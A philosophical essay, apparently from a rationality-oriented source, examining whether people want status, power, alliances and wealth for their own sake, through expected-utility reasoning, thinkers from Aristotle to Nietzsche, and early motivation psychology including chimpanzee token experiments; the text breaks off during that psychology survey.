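# Are Status, Power, Alliances and Resources Wanted for Their Own Sake?

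## Wanting something for its own sake

People work hard to gain allies, status, power and wealth, often without being able to say what they want them for. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone wants these things for their own sake or only as a means to something else, and psychologists and evolutionary theorists now debate it too. The answer bears on the complexity of value thesis, which claims that no short description is enough to derive everything humans value. If people want each of the four for its own sake, and none of these wants derives from another, a full description of human values has to list them all. A shorter description might be enough if all four wants come from a single drive.

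Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, wants to become head of her department. The job pays more, has a title that colleagues notice, and would give her the final say on hiring and the rota. She would also join the other department heads, who tend to back one another when money is short. When asked why she wants the promotion, Ruth mentions her mortgage, and when asked why she wants to pay it off, she talks about security. If the questions continue, she will eventually say that she just wants it.

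The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) asks the same sequence of questions about the goodness of helping people in need, and argues that the sequence has to stop at something whose goodness does not come from anything further. John Dewey, however, held that an end in one context is a means in another, and Monroe Beardsley denied that anything has value except through its relation to something else. That dispute is about what is good, while the difficulty with what a person wants is more practical, since Ruth's answers may end at several different things and she may be wrong about which.

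### Means, ends and parts

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, whether or not it is also useful. An instrumental value is something a person wants only because it leads to something else she wants. If Ruth wants her colleagues' respect for its own sake, respect is a terminal value for her, even if she also knows that respected people get the better shifts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, gives the distinction a mathematical form in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. His example is a man whose sister has pneumonia and who wants to give her penicillin. The man has a set of possible actions A, a set of possible outcomes O, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a set of beliefs about how probable each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action is

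EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O.

Let U be 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, and let her chance of living be 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without. Giving penicillin then scores 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the man gives it. Penicillin is not part of U. If he learned that the drug did nothing and her chance was 0.3 either way, the two actions would score the same and he would have no reason to want penicillin, but U would not change. Terminal values are part of U, while instrumental values depend on beliefs about what leads to what and change with those beliefs. Yudkowsky notes that instrumental values do not appear in this bare version of the model, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They appear once the model includes intermediate events that reliably lead to the outcome, and then they serve as a shortcut in planning. English uses the same word for both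 kinds of value, since the man "wants" to save his sister and "wants" to give her penicillin.

A person can also want something as a form of something else, which differs from wanting it as a means or as an end. Ruth may want the promotion as a form of being respected. The hospital's choice of her over the other candidates is itself an act of respect, even if nobody treats her differently afterwards. Similarly, a man who wants to dance may want to waltz because waltzing is a form of dancing, not a means to it. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes whether we value a thing as a means from whether it is of ultimate concern or contributes to something larger. The philosopher Rae Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) describes a related case in which Rudolph values his wedding ring because of his marriage, not for itself or for its effects.

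This affects how many terminal values we count. If Ruth wants the promotion as an instance of respect, then respect is the terminal value and the promotion is not a separate one. Respect might in turn be an instance of something broader that people want, in which case it would not be a separate terminal value either.

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated two distinctions that others had treated as one. Whether people value something as an end or as a means is a fact about the people, while whether it has its value in itself or gets it from elsewhere is a fact about the thing. Langton's miser values money for its own sake, even though money is good only for what it buys. Money is therefore a terminal value for him. Telling him that coins have no worth in themselves might be a criticism, but it would not make that description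 false.

The dispute over status, power, allies and wealth is about what people value as ends, so lists of what is good in itself cannot settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints a long list that William Frankena drew up in 1973. It includes friendship, power and "good reputation, honor, esteem", but not wealth. The list gives some indication of which goods philosophers have been willing to defend, but it is rather weak evidence of what Ruth wants for its own sake.

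If the two contrasts are separate, as Korsgaard argues, Ruth can want a mark of rank such as a title for its own sake, even though its appeal comes from how other people respond to it. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes as traditional the older view that valuing a thing for its own sake just is valuing it for its internal properties. On that view, Ruth would have little reason to want a title for its own sake, because it has hardly any internal properties worth wanting.

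### What "basic" can mean

Someone who calls the desire for status basic may mean that people now want status for its own sake. They may also mean that the desire is innate, or that it had an evolutionary function, that is, selection favoured it because of its effect on survival and reproduction. Or they may mean that people would keep the desire if they thought it over. Ruth's case shows that one of these four claims can be true while another is false.

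Suppose someone wants her colleagues' respect and would still want it even if nothing else came of it. In that case, respect is currently a terminal value for her.

Wanting something for its own sake doesn't settle whether she was born wanting it. An innate drive is an unlearned disposition to find certain situations rewarding or unpleasant, and it is hard to believe that anyone has one for running a hospital pharmacy. Her want for the post is a learned value, acquired through experience. The origin of her want for respect is less clear. She may have an unlearned liking for being looked up to, or she may have learned to want praise for its own sake because it so regularly came with comfort and attention when she was small. Nobody could tell which is true by watching her at forty.

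Many theorists hold that high status helped people survive and reproduce throughout human history, according to the psychologists Anderson, Hildreth and Howland in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015). If they are right, this function explains why people want status, but it need not be what they are aiming at. Ruth may have decided against having children and still want respect just as much. Nor does a function prove that a want is terminal. Yudkowsky points out that an agent that cared only about spreading its genes would not need to value eating separately, because it could work out that it had to eat to survive and reproduce. People might have treated rank the same way, as a means, so the claim that selection turned it into an end needs a separate argument.

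On reflection, Ruth may also notice that she thinks little of the people whose respect she craves, and wish that the craving would go away. G. E. Moore discussed and rejected the idea that for something to be good is for it to be something "that we desire to desire". The idea may well fail as an account of goodness, but the phrase is useful for describing Ruth, who desires respect but does not desire to desire it. Respect is a terminal value that she would give up if she could. By contrast, she might want authority only as a way to cut dispensing errors and, on reflection, entirely approve of that want.

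Psychologists tend to say "fundamental" where others say "basic", and they combine the questions differently. Anderson and colleagues take four criteria from earlier theories of motivation. Getting the thing, or failing to get it, must affect long-term well-being and health; the motive must drive a wide range of behaviour; it must be nonderivative, an end goal and not a by-product of some other motive; and it must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. The nonderivative criterion comes closest to asking whether the want is terminal, and none of the four concerns reflection. Universality is mainly a sign that a motive is innate, and an imperfect one. As Anderson and colleagues say, status differences seem to arise in every human group and bring rewards wherever they arise, which would be enough to teach nearly everyone to want status even if no one were born wanting it.

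Their example of a derivative want is a child's desire for ice cream, which they treat as a lower-level form of hunger. The child wants the ice cream itself, not as part of a plan to relieve hunger. So a want can be terminal for the person who has it and still derive from an underlying drive. A value is therefore basic, in the strict sense that bears on the complexity of value thesis, only if the person wants the thing for its own sake and the want does not derive from another drive.

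### Status, power, resources and alliances

Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. It depends on the group, so someone can have a lot of it at work and little at home. Anderson and colleagues argue that people grant it in a kind of exchange, to those who seem able and willing to help them. A junior pharmacist, for example, defers to Ruth to get her advice. The dispute is about whether Ruth wants that deference only as a means to something else or also for its own sake.

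People can gain rank through prestige, which means being admired, or through dominance, which means being feared. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich write that people seek out and imitate someone with prestige, but avoid a dominant person and give way to him. Researchers use the word "status" differently, which causes some confusion. Anderson and colleagues equate it with prestige and leave dominance out of their review, whereas Zeng and colleagues apply it to rank gained either way. One person can have both prestige and dominance, since an admired leader attracts a coalition and can then use it to punish the disloyal.

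Power is control over outcomes, especially over what happens to other people. A person can have power without status. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who got his job through nepotism, whose staff obey him because they have to but do not respect him. Resources are goods, money and other assets that a person can put to many uses. They can also be separate from status, as in a university research group of the 1950s where status depended on technical skill, not income. An alliance is a lasting relationship in which people can count on each other's support. Alliances range from friendships to political coalitions. Being allied with someone is different from liking them. Ruth may be fond of a colleague who would never take her side, and two heads of department who dislike each other may vote together for years.

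There is no strong reason to expect the same answer for status, power, alliances and resources. Money seems to be the clearest example of a mere means, since a banknote does nothing for its owner until someone accepts it, but misers suggest that people can come to want money for itself. Power is harder to judge because control over outcomes helps with almost any aim. People would pursue it even if nobody wanted it for its own sake, so the fact that they pursue it is little evidence that they do. Anderson and colleagues remark that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. Zeng and colleagues review studies in which infants of six to ten months used size and strength to predict who would give way and who would get the resources. These findings suggest that people develop early, and probably inherit, an ability to recognise dominance, but they don't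 show that people want it.

Alliances may need two separate answers, because a person can want a friend for the friend's own sake and a coalition partner for his vote. Status is hard to assess because respect rarely comes without other benefits, such as help, attention and better access to scarce goods, so it is hard for an observer to tell whether a person wants the respect itself or those benefits.

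### The removal test

One way to separate the wants in such a package is to remove the supposed end and see whether the person still wants the means. In Yudkowsky's example, someone wants chocolate, which a supermarket a mile away has in stock. He therefore wants to drive there, so he wants to get into the car, so he wants to open its door, and he puts his keys in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. He takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza. He no longer wants to drive, open the car door or carry his keys, but he still wants chocolate. In the formula, the news changed P(O | A) but not U.

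Suppose Ruth pays off the mortgage with an inheritance. If she then withdraws her application, she wanted the post for the salary. If she doesn't withdraw it, she wants something else from the post, or wants the post itself.

A related procedure in experimental psychology, the outcome-devaluation test, makes the end less desirable instead of breaking its link to the means. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let it eat its fill of the pellets, or make it sick after it eats them, and put it back with the lever, which now delivers nothing. After moderate training, the rat presses less than it would for food it still wanted, but after very long training it keeps pressing.

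The overtrained rat shows one weakness of the removal test. It keeps pressing the lever out of habit after the purpose is gone, but nobody would conclude that it values lever-pressing for its own sake. People do similar things. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave participants stale or fresh popcorn. Those with a strong popcorn habit ate as much of the stale as of the fresh, though only in a cinema. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) use the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows builders have closed it.

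This may not weaken the test much for human ambitions. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the overtraining effect in people and never succeeded. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists, some in 6 training trials and others in 99. When the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, the students with the longer training were no more likely to keep protecting it. The two experiments in *The status of human goal-directed actions after manipulations of the action-outcome contingency* also found that people's actions depended on whether they still wanted the outcome, even after the actions had stopped producing it. Habits of the popcorn kind are short responses that a familiar place sets off, and the professor changes course as soon as he notices his mistake. A campaign for promotion takes months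 and a lot of new planning. If Ruth continues hers after the inheritance, knowing that she does not need the money, habit is probably a small part of the explanation.

The other weakness seems more serious for status and power. When one end is removed, another that nobody has noticed may remain. Ruth no longer needs the salary, but the post would still bring respect. If the appointment were secret, no one could respect her for it, but it would still give her control over the rota. Without that control, she might still be hoping for allies or a better chance at the next job. Resources are the extreme case, because money serves ends that its owner has not yet thought of, and no experimenter can remove those. Ruth's own testimony is of limited help. Yudkowsky doubts that people store the history of how they came to value things, and he calls the attempt to recover it "error-prone".

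Anderson and colleagues face the same difficulty in their statistical analysis. To show that people want status for its own sake, they ask whether status still predicts well-being after controlling for how accepted and liked people feel. This is a sensible test of the rival theory they had in mind, that people seek status to belong. It does not test whether people seek status for the control it gives them or for the things that others let them have.

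The removal test can also make the opposite mistake and treat an end as a mere means. Yudkowsky's man would not save his sister if her survival caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, yet it would be odd to say that he wants her alive only because he expects no black hole. Korsgaard's more everyday example is that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes, but only if they are useful. Power could be like this for Ruth. She might enjoy running the department for its own sake, but lose all interest in the post if the hospital took away its real work.

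## Honour, power and money in philosophy from Aristotle to Nietzsche

Philosophers used a version of the removal test long before psychologists did. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 335 BC), Aristotle says people would choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue even if nothing further resulted from them. He groups wealth with flutes and other instruments, which people choose for the sake of something else. Honour here roughly means status, the esteem of one's fellow citizens and the offices and marks of respect that go with it.

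### Wealth as a tool, honour as evidence

Aristotle ranks ends by how "final" they are. He says people choose wealth only for the sake of other things. They choose honour for itself, but also because they expect it to help make them happy. They choose happiness, by which he means living well and doing well, only for itself. On this account honour is a terminal value, though not the highest one, and wealth is instrumental. He calls wealth "merely useful" and spends little time defending the claim. But he remarks that the same man will identify happiness with health when ill and with wealth when poor, so people who call wealth their goal may often just be naming what they lack.

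Aristotle says that people choose honour for itself, but two chapters earlier he says that they seem to pursue it in order to be sure of their own goodness. His evidence is that they want to be honoured for their virtue, by people who have practical wisdom and who know them. If they cared only about honour, a stranger's applause would do as well. He concludes that virtue is better than honour even by the standards of those who seek honour. In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he goes further and says that people choose honour only "incidentally", not for its own sake. Most enjoy it from the powerful because they hope for favours later, while those who want it from good men want to confirm their opinion of themselves.

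The two remarks in Book I are compatible. A person can want something both as evidence and for itself, and honour can be worth less than virtue and still be worth something. When a good judge honours Ruth for her work, the honour is itself a judgement that her work is good, so the assurance comes with the honour rather than later, as a favour would. She would therefore still have the assurance, and still choose the honour, if nothing further resulted from it. This reading makes both remarks true, but it weakens the claim that honour is an end. Honour passes Aristotle's test only because the test leaves in place the assurance Ruth wants it for. Her want for honour needs no later benefit, but it still derives from her want to be good at her job.

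The passage in Book VIII is harder to fit in, since it contradicts Book I. It may describe what most people want, while Book I describes honour at its best. In Book I Aristotle lists only "certain" honours among the things people pursue even in isolation from other goods, and the honour a man seeks from a rich patron is presumably not one of them. He never makes this distinction himself, so this is a guess about how he would have resolved the contradiction.

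Aristotle treats affection differently. He says people delight in being loved for its own sake, and concludes that friendship is desirable in itself. To show the value of loving, he cites some mothers who give their children to others to bring up and go on loving them without asking for love in return, content to see them do well. He also distinguishes such affection from what we might call alliances. In friendships of utility, a poor man and a rich man might each supply what the other lacks, and the friendship lasts only as long as the advantages do.

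Book I also contains an early argument against reducing all ends to one. Plato's followers held that a single Form, the Good itself, makes all good things good. Aristotle replies that if honour, wisdom and pleasure are all good in themselves, the same account of goodness should fit each of them, as the same account of whiteness fits snow and white lead, but he finds that the accounts differ. His argument is about what makes things good, not what people want, so it bears only indirectly on the complexity of value thesis. But it shows that Aristotle could think happiness was the one final end without thinking that everything people value has something in common.

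### Wanting more without end

In the *Politics*, Aristotle asks why some people never have enough wealth if it is only a tool. A tool's purpose limits how much of it anyone needs, so someone who wants money for a house has enough once he can pay for the house. But money-makers increase their hoard of coin without limit, and so seem to pursue it as an end, the way a doctor pursues health. Aristotle thinks they are mistaken, and compares them to Midas, who had plenty of gold but no food. They confuse managing a household, which takes a certain amount of money, with trading for profit, which has no stopping point, because both use the same coins. He traces this confusion to unlimited desires, which lead people to want unlimited means of satisfying them.

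Thomas Hobbes thought people could pursue honour, power and money without making a mistake. *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), defines power as a man's present means to obtain some future apparent good. Some power consists in outstanding faculties of body or mind, such as strength, eloquence or prudence. The rest, which he calls instrumental, consists of things people acquire and use to acquire more, including riches, reputation and friends. Friends are power because they are "strengths united". Riches are power if their owner is generous, because generosity brings him friends and servants, but a rich man who gives nothing away only attracts envy and has nobody to defend him. A reputation for power is also power, because it attracts followers who need protection.

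Hobbes explains honour in the same way. To honour someone is to show that you value him highly, and his value is what others would give for the use of his power. Obedience, requests for help and large gifts all honour a person because they show that he is thought powerful. Justice is irrelevant to honour, and Hobbes points out that the ancients thought they were honouring Jupiter when they put his adulteries into their poems. He also describes two kings of Persia. One honoured a subject by having him led through the streets in royal robes. The other let a man wear such a robe, but only as the king's fool, which made it a disgrace. Wearing the robe was an honour only when it showed the king's favour, because that favour was power.

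So Hobbes treats status, wealth and alliances as forms of power, and power as a means. More recent writers have tried to formalise this idea with a measure of control. In the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes says that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He argues that a man cannot be sure of keeping his present means to live well unless he acquires more, so the desire does not always come from hope of greater pleasure or an inability to be content with moderate power.

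Suppose two neighbouring landowners each feel safe only with two more guards than the other. One has ten guards, so the other hires until he has twelve, and the first then hires until he has fourteen. The numbers rise for as long as both can pay, although neither landowner likes guards and both would rather spend the money on wine. If a reliable court and police force protected them, both would dismiss all their guards. In the expected-utility formula, the guards affect only the probability that each man keeps what he has. They do not appear in U, and it would be a mistake to infer from the continued hiring that they do.

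Hobbes's explanation therefore undermines Aristotle's use of unlimited pursuit as a sign that someone treats a thing as an end, because insecurity can produce the same behaviour. The explanation applies only if people expect to go on having wants they cannot yet foresee, and if rivals can take away what they have. Hobbes thinks both conditions hold for nearly everyone, since he denies that there is any final good in which a satisfied mind could rest. This does not prove that nobody wants power for its own sake. Either motive would produce the same restlessness, so people who are already safe would provide better evidence.

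Hobbes briefly considers kings whose power is already secure, and they fit his theory less well. Once kings have secured their power by laws at home and wars abroad, he says, some want fame from new conquests, some want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want admiration for their skill in some art. A king whose position is safe has little to gain from such admiration. The desire for posthumous fame fits the theory even less well. Hobbes says that such fame is not pointless, because people take a present delight in foreseeing it and in the benefit it may bring to their descendants. Only the benefit to descendants makes fame a means, and Hobbes does not explain why anyone should delight in foreseeing praise they will never hear.

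### Pleasure and the want that comes before it

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, argued that fame pleases people because they already want it, against the view that pleasure is all they ever want. His 1726 sermon *Upon the Love of Our Neighbor* distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from passions for particular things such as food, revenge or reputation. People moved by self-love want outside things only as means to happiness, while people moved by a passion want the thing itself. Butler wanted to show that benevolence is no more suspicious than any other motive, so it helped him to point out that ambition is equally a desire for something outside oneself. If one man makes honour his end and another the public good, and both succeed, Butler thinks they enjoy their success equally.

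David Hume, in *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), applies the argument to fame and power. He compares the desire for them to hunger, which makes people seek food before they have any thought of the pleasure of eating. Nature, he says, must likewise give people "an original propensity to fame" before they can get any pleasure from fame or pursue it out of self-love. "If I have no vanity, I take no delight in praise," he writes, and he holds that without ambition he would not enjoy power either.

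1. Some people take pleasure in fame.
2. A thing gives someone pleasure only if it satisfies an appetite or desire that she already has. Butler's example is that eating food would please us no more than swallowing a stone if we had no appetite for food.
3. So a person who takes pleasure in fame already had some desire that fame satisfies.
4. That desire was not a desire for the pleasure of fame, because the pleasure depends on the desire and could not have come first.
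5. So she desired fame itself.

Step 2 is too strong. Someone who walks past a bakery with her mind on something else can enjoy the smell of bread without having wanted to smell it, and a baby likes sugar the first time it tastes it. Hume's word "propensity" allows a weaker version, in which people need only be disposed to enjoy fame when they get it. The argument then establishes an innate drive, but not a terminal value. A child might discover that praise feels good and then seek it only for the feeling. Butler and Hume have not ruled that out, and a hedonist could accept everything they say about where the pleasure comes from.

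A desire for pleasure cannot explain the pursuit of fame on its own. If we know only that Ruth wants pleasure, we cannot predict whether she will apply for the promotion, learn the cello or swallow stones. We also need to know what pleases her, which depends on how she is made or what has happened to her. Even if pleasure is all that everyone is after, a full description of human values must still list the things people find pleasant, so the reduction to pleasure does little to shorten it.

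Step 5 has a different fault. The desire that comes before the pleasure need not be a desire for fame. A man caught in heavy rain is delighted when someone hands him an umbrella because he already wanted to be dry. Money is an even clearer example. Even if, as Hume might put it, a person without any avarice would take no delight in a legacy, it would not follow that anyone has an original desire for money. In the same way, the desire behind the pleasure of fame might be Aristotle's desire to be sure of one's merit, or Hobbes's desire to be safe. The desire for fame could then derive from some other desire, as long as that was not simply the desire for pleasure.

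In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume had classed ambition and vanity as indirect passions, which come from pleasure and pain together with other qualities. Later in the book he explains the love of fame mostly through sympathy, by which other people's opinions of us become our own feelings. He adds that praise pleases us more when it comes from people we respect, which is close to Aristotle's observation. The "original propensity" of 1751 can be read as shorthand for this account. If so, even Hume thought that the desire for fame arises from something else.

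Hume's general argument against such reductions is more useful. He thinks a love of simplicity has led philosophers to resolve every passion into self-love by a "philosophical chymistry". He grants that in physics the hidden cause is often the true one, but thinks the obvious cause of a passion is probably the right one, because subtle reasoning has so little power to move anybody. He compares explaining grief by some refined thought of self-interest to supposing that the tiny wheels of a watch could move a loaded wagon. His best case is a man who grieves for a friend who depended on his patronage. Had the friend been his patron, the man might have been grieving for the lost benefit even if he believed his grief was unselfish, but here there was no such benefit to lose. This is the removal test again, and it seems to me fairly strong evidence that some people want friends for their own sake.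 Hume gives no comparable case for fame.

The wagon comparison counts against the view that we calculate our advantage at the moment we want something, but not against the suggestion that we once wanted fame for its advantages and later stopped thinking of them.

### From means to end

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argues that people desire nothing except happiness, but he acknowledges that virtue, money, power and fame seem to be exceptions. His main example is the miser. Mill says money is originally no more desirable than any heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people want to possess money more than they want to use it, and this desire may keep growing while their desires for everything it could buy fade.

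Mill's explanation is association, the process by which two ideas that regularly occur together become linked in the mind. A young man wants food, comfort and company, and uses money to get them. After he has done this often enough, the thought of money pleases him even when he isn't thinking about what he will do with it. He enjoys simply having it, and losing some makes him unhappy even if he can still afford everything he was going to buy. He now wants money for its own sake, and it has become, in Mill's phrase, "part of the end". Mill thinks this is lucky for us on the whole, since without such acquired pleasures people would have only their primitive ones, which are fewer and do not last as long.

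Unlike Hume's account, Mill's can explain how someone comes to want a thing that no one could be born wanting, such as money or the headship of a hospital pharmacy. But Mill treats money differently from power and fame. He says that power and fame have "a certain amount of immediate pleasure" attached to them, which at least seems to belong to them naturally, and that money has none. He attributes the strength of the desire for power and fame to association, but not the whole desire. He therefore partly accepts the original propensity that Hume claimed, and his theory fully explains only the desire for money.

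Mill's account has to explain why some people hoard money but hardly anyone hoards door keys, which also come regularly before the comforts of home. He would presumably answer that money, power and fame help with nearly every desire a person has, and so gain many more associations than a key, which helps with one or two. This is plausible, and it would explain why these three goods and not others become ends for so many people. But Mill supports it only with introspection and common observation. He doesn't say how many pairings it takes to turn a means into an end, or why most people who have used money all their lives remain willing to spend it. Psychologists later studied the same process as "learned drives" and "functional autonomy".

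Hobbes would explain the miser differently. An old man has fewer appetites than he used to, but he has more to fear because he can no longer earn. If he saves harder every year, he may just want security. Mill's observation that the desire to possess money grows as other desires fall off therefore does not show that the miser wants money for its own sake. A better test would be a miser who is dying of something curable and refuses to pay the doctor. Security cannot be his reason, because money will not protect him once he is dead. He might be acting from habit, since Mill himself says that people sometimes keep doing from habit what they no longer desire. Mill distinguishes habit from desire by whether the person still takes pleasure in the thing. If the dying miser has his coins brought to the bed and is happier for counting them, Mill seems right that he wants money for its own sake.

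G. E. Moore thought Mill's passage on money was a muddle. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argues that because Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, money can be part of happiness only if coins are part of a feeling. If we cannot tell coins from feelings, he says, we may as well call a cab-horse St Paul's Cathedral. In Moore's view, Mill claimed that people desire only happiness, then admitted that they desire money for its own sake, and hid the contradiction by treating a means to happiness as part of happiness. Moore adds that Mill confuses what people desire with what is desirable.

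Part of this criticism is unfair. Mill says that something "once desired as an instrument" later comes to be desired for its own sake, not that a means is the same thing as a part of happiness. The same thing can without contradiction be only a means for someone at twenty and an end at sixty. Nor does Mill have to hold that the miser's coins are in the miser's mind. He says that the mere possession of money makes the miser happy, and that people who love virtue for its own sake do so because the consciousness of having it is a pleasure. A defender can therefore say that the part of happiness in question is the miser's enjoyment of being rich. Enjoying music can likewise be part of a listener's happiness even though the orchestra is outside the listener's mind.

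But if the part of happiness is the enjoyment of money, Mill has to say whether the miser wants the enjoyment or the money itself. If he wants the enjoyment, money is once again a means, and Mill has not explained how anyone desires it for itself. If he wants the money, he wants something other than pleasure, and the claim that people desire only pleasure is false. Mill sometimes avoids the choice by calling happiness a "concrete whole" made up of the things a person has come to desire. On that definition people do desire only happiness, but we learn nothing from this about what they desire, since anything a person wants for its own sake counts as part of happiness.

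I think Moore is right to reject Mill's hedonism, but that his objection doesn't refute Mill's psychology. Someone could reject Mill's claim about happiness and still hold that money starts as a means and becomes an end through association. The psychology is also the part that matters for the complexity of value thesis. A want formed this way is terminal but not basic, because it grew out of other wants.

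### Power as the root

Hobbes and Mill both start from other wants and arrive at power. Friedrich Nietzsche reversed the order. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he claims that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the common results. On this view people will risk their safety for power, which Hobbes thought they sought in order to be safe. *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, likewise reverses Mill's order by describing happiness as the feeling that one's power is growing and that one is overcoming a resistance. Nietzsche keeps Butler and Hume's view that a want comes before the pleasure of satisfying it, but replaces their long list of wants with one, the will to power.

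It is not obvious what Nietzsche means by power. The philosopher Bernard Reginster, in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), interprets the will to power as a will to overcome resistance. This is a better reading than control over other people, which would make the theory implausible because much of what people do has no effect on anyone else. A climber wants to reach the top of a mountain, but she also wants the climb to be hard. A cable car would get her to the top without the difficulty she wants. Once she has reached the top, she has nothing left to overcome, so she looks for a harder mountain. This gives another explanation of why ambition has no natural end, one that does not depend on fear of losing what one has.

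On Reginster's reading, power in Nietzsche's sense is nearly the opposite of secure control. A ruler whom nobody could resist would have complete control but could not satisfy his will to power. The reading also implies that rank and money are attractive because rivals want them too, so Ruth should care less about the headship if no one else applied. Perhaps she would care a little less. But heirs who received titles and fortunes without a struggle do not usually seem to regard them as worthless, which is easier to explain on Hobbes's account than on this one.

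Another difficulty with calling such a will the root of all the others is that it cannot operate alone. A person who wanted only to overcome resistance would meet none, because an obstacle is always an obstacle to some other aim. Climbers, for example, meet resistance only because they want to get up the mountain. So on Reginster's reading the will to power depends on other desires and could not have produced all of them. It might still explain why people pursue certain aims so hard, or why they choose difficult ones.

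Nietzsche often writes as if the theory applied much more widely. In *The Gay Science* (1882) he treats both helping and hurting people as ways of exercising power over them. *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) finds the same will in ascetics, who starve and humiliate themselves because they have turned their power against their own bodies. With enough ingenuity, any act can be described this way. A nurse exercises power, and so does a torturer. A man exercises power over his enemy whether he fights him or surrenders to shame him. But if every possible act would confirm the theory, it gives us no reason to expect one act instead of another, so it doesn't explain any of them.

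Butler had already answered a theory with this fault. His opponents called every motive self-love, arguing that even a generous impulse is a person's own and pleases him when he satisfies it. Butler replied that people may use words as they like, but that we would then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out his own advantage from one who ruins himself to help a friend. Similarly, if the nurse and the torturer both act from the will to power, we still have to answer the original question of what makes one a nurse and the other a torturer.

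Reginster's version escapes the charge because some behaviour would count against it. It says that people want difficulty, but they often take the lift, accept legacies and enjoy warm baths. It is therefore probably false as a theory of everything people do, but quite plausible as an account of one motive among several. Nietzsche may not have intended much more than this. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he only supposes that all our drives are forms of the will to power, and scholars still disagree about how firmly he believed it.

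### Four positions

By 1900 philosophers had given four answers to the question of why people want honour, power and money. The first is that people want such things only as means, as Hobbes thought of power and Aristotle of wealth. The second, held by Butler and Hume, is that people have an original passion for them. The third is that they begin as means and become ends, as Mill said of money. The fourth, Nietzsche's, is that people wanted power all along and their other desires come from it.

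A single removal test will not distinguish all four views. If someone loses interest in a title as soon as it stops bringing her anything else, that supports Hobbes. If she still wants it, that fits Hume, Mill and Nietzsche. To choose between Hume and Mill, we would need to know her past. A want that comes from association should be missing in someone for whom praise had never led to anything good, while an original passion should be there anyway. To test Nietzsche's answer, we would need evidence about her *other* wants, which should weaken when they offer her no power. None of these philosophers could collect such evidence, and they mostly relied on well-chosen examples.

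The answers can also be combined. A person might want money through association, friends by nature and a committee seat only for what it brings. Most of these writers allowed for some mixture. Aristotle separated honour from wealth, and Mill separated power and fame from money. The single-root theories of Hobbes and Nietzsche are simpler, but they have the most trouble explaining particular cases, such as the secure king who wants applause and the heir who is pleased with his title.

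## Psychology's lists of basic motives, 1908 to 2000

In the twentieth century psychologists tried to find out which wants are original by watching animals, questioning people and running experiments. One of the first was William McDougall, whose *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908) traced all human striving to about a dozen inborn instincts. Besides flight, pugnacity and parental care, he listed self-assertion, a herding instinct and an instinct to acquire things, which made the wants for rank, company and property original. He held that everything else people pursue draws its energy from these instincts. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport complained that on this theory a collector of bric-a-brac, an old philanthropist and a mother of many children are all acting from the parental instinct.

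McDougall had no agreed way of deciding what belonged on his list. Other writers made their own lists, and in 1924 the sociologist Luther Bernard counted thousands of proposed instincts in the literature. If the only evidence for an instinct of acquisition is that people acquire things, the instinct does not explain why they do. Allport thought the disagreement between the lists was evidence against all of them, but it may only show that the writers were guessing.

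Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, went to the other extreme in the 1940s and started from a few bodily needs, which produce what he called primary drives. In his theory, whatever reduces a primary drive is rewarding, and things that regularly accompany the reduction become rewarding too. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) described this as the common view among psychologists and sociologists, who took hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex as basic and treated every other motive, including love, as a secondary drive. A hungry baby repeatedly sees its mother as her milk relieves its hunger, until the sight of her is rewarding without the milk. Her smile becomes rewarding because it comes with her, and other people's smiles because they resemble hers. By this account, such associations are why Ruth works hard for a hospital board's approval forty years later.

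This is Mill's theory of association, with every chain starting from a bodily need. On this theory, Ruth can want approval for its own sake, since she need not be thinking of milk, but none of the four wants is basic.

### Chimpanzees with wages

Money was the easiest case to test, because no animal is born wanting tokens. John Wolfe of the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology published the standard experiment in 1936. According to Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of his work, he taught six young chimpanzees to use a vending machine that gave one grape for each white poker chip. He also threw down brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. At first the chimpanzees grabbed both, but within days they were stealing white chips from one another and leaving the slugs on the floor.

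Wolfe then gave the chimpanzees a machine that released one grape each time they lifted a weighted handle, and later filled it with chips. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes, but not at all for slugs. One chimpanzee, Velt, stopped working if he had to wait an hour to spend his chips. Moos and Bimba would work for chips they could not use until the next day, and Moos once earned 185 in ten minutes. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite this experiment and two others as showing that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to the food it buys.

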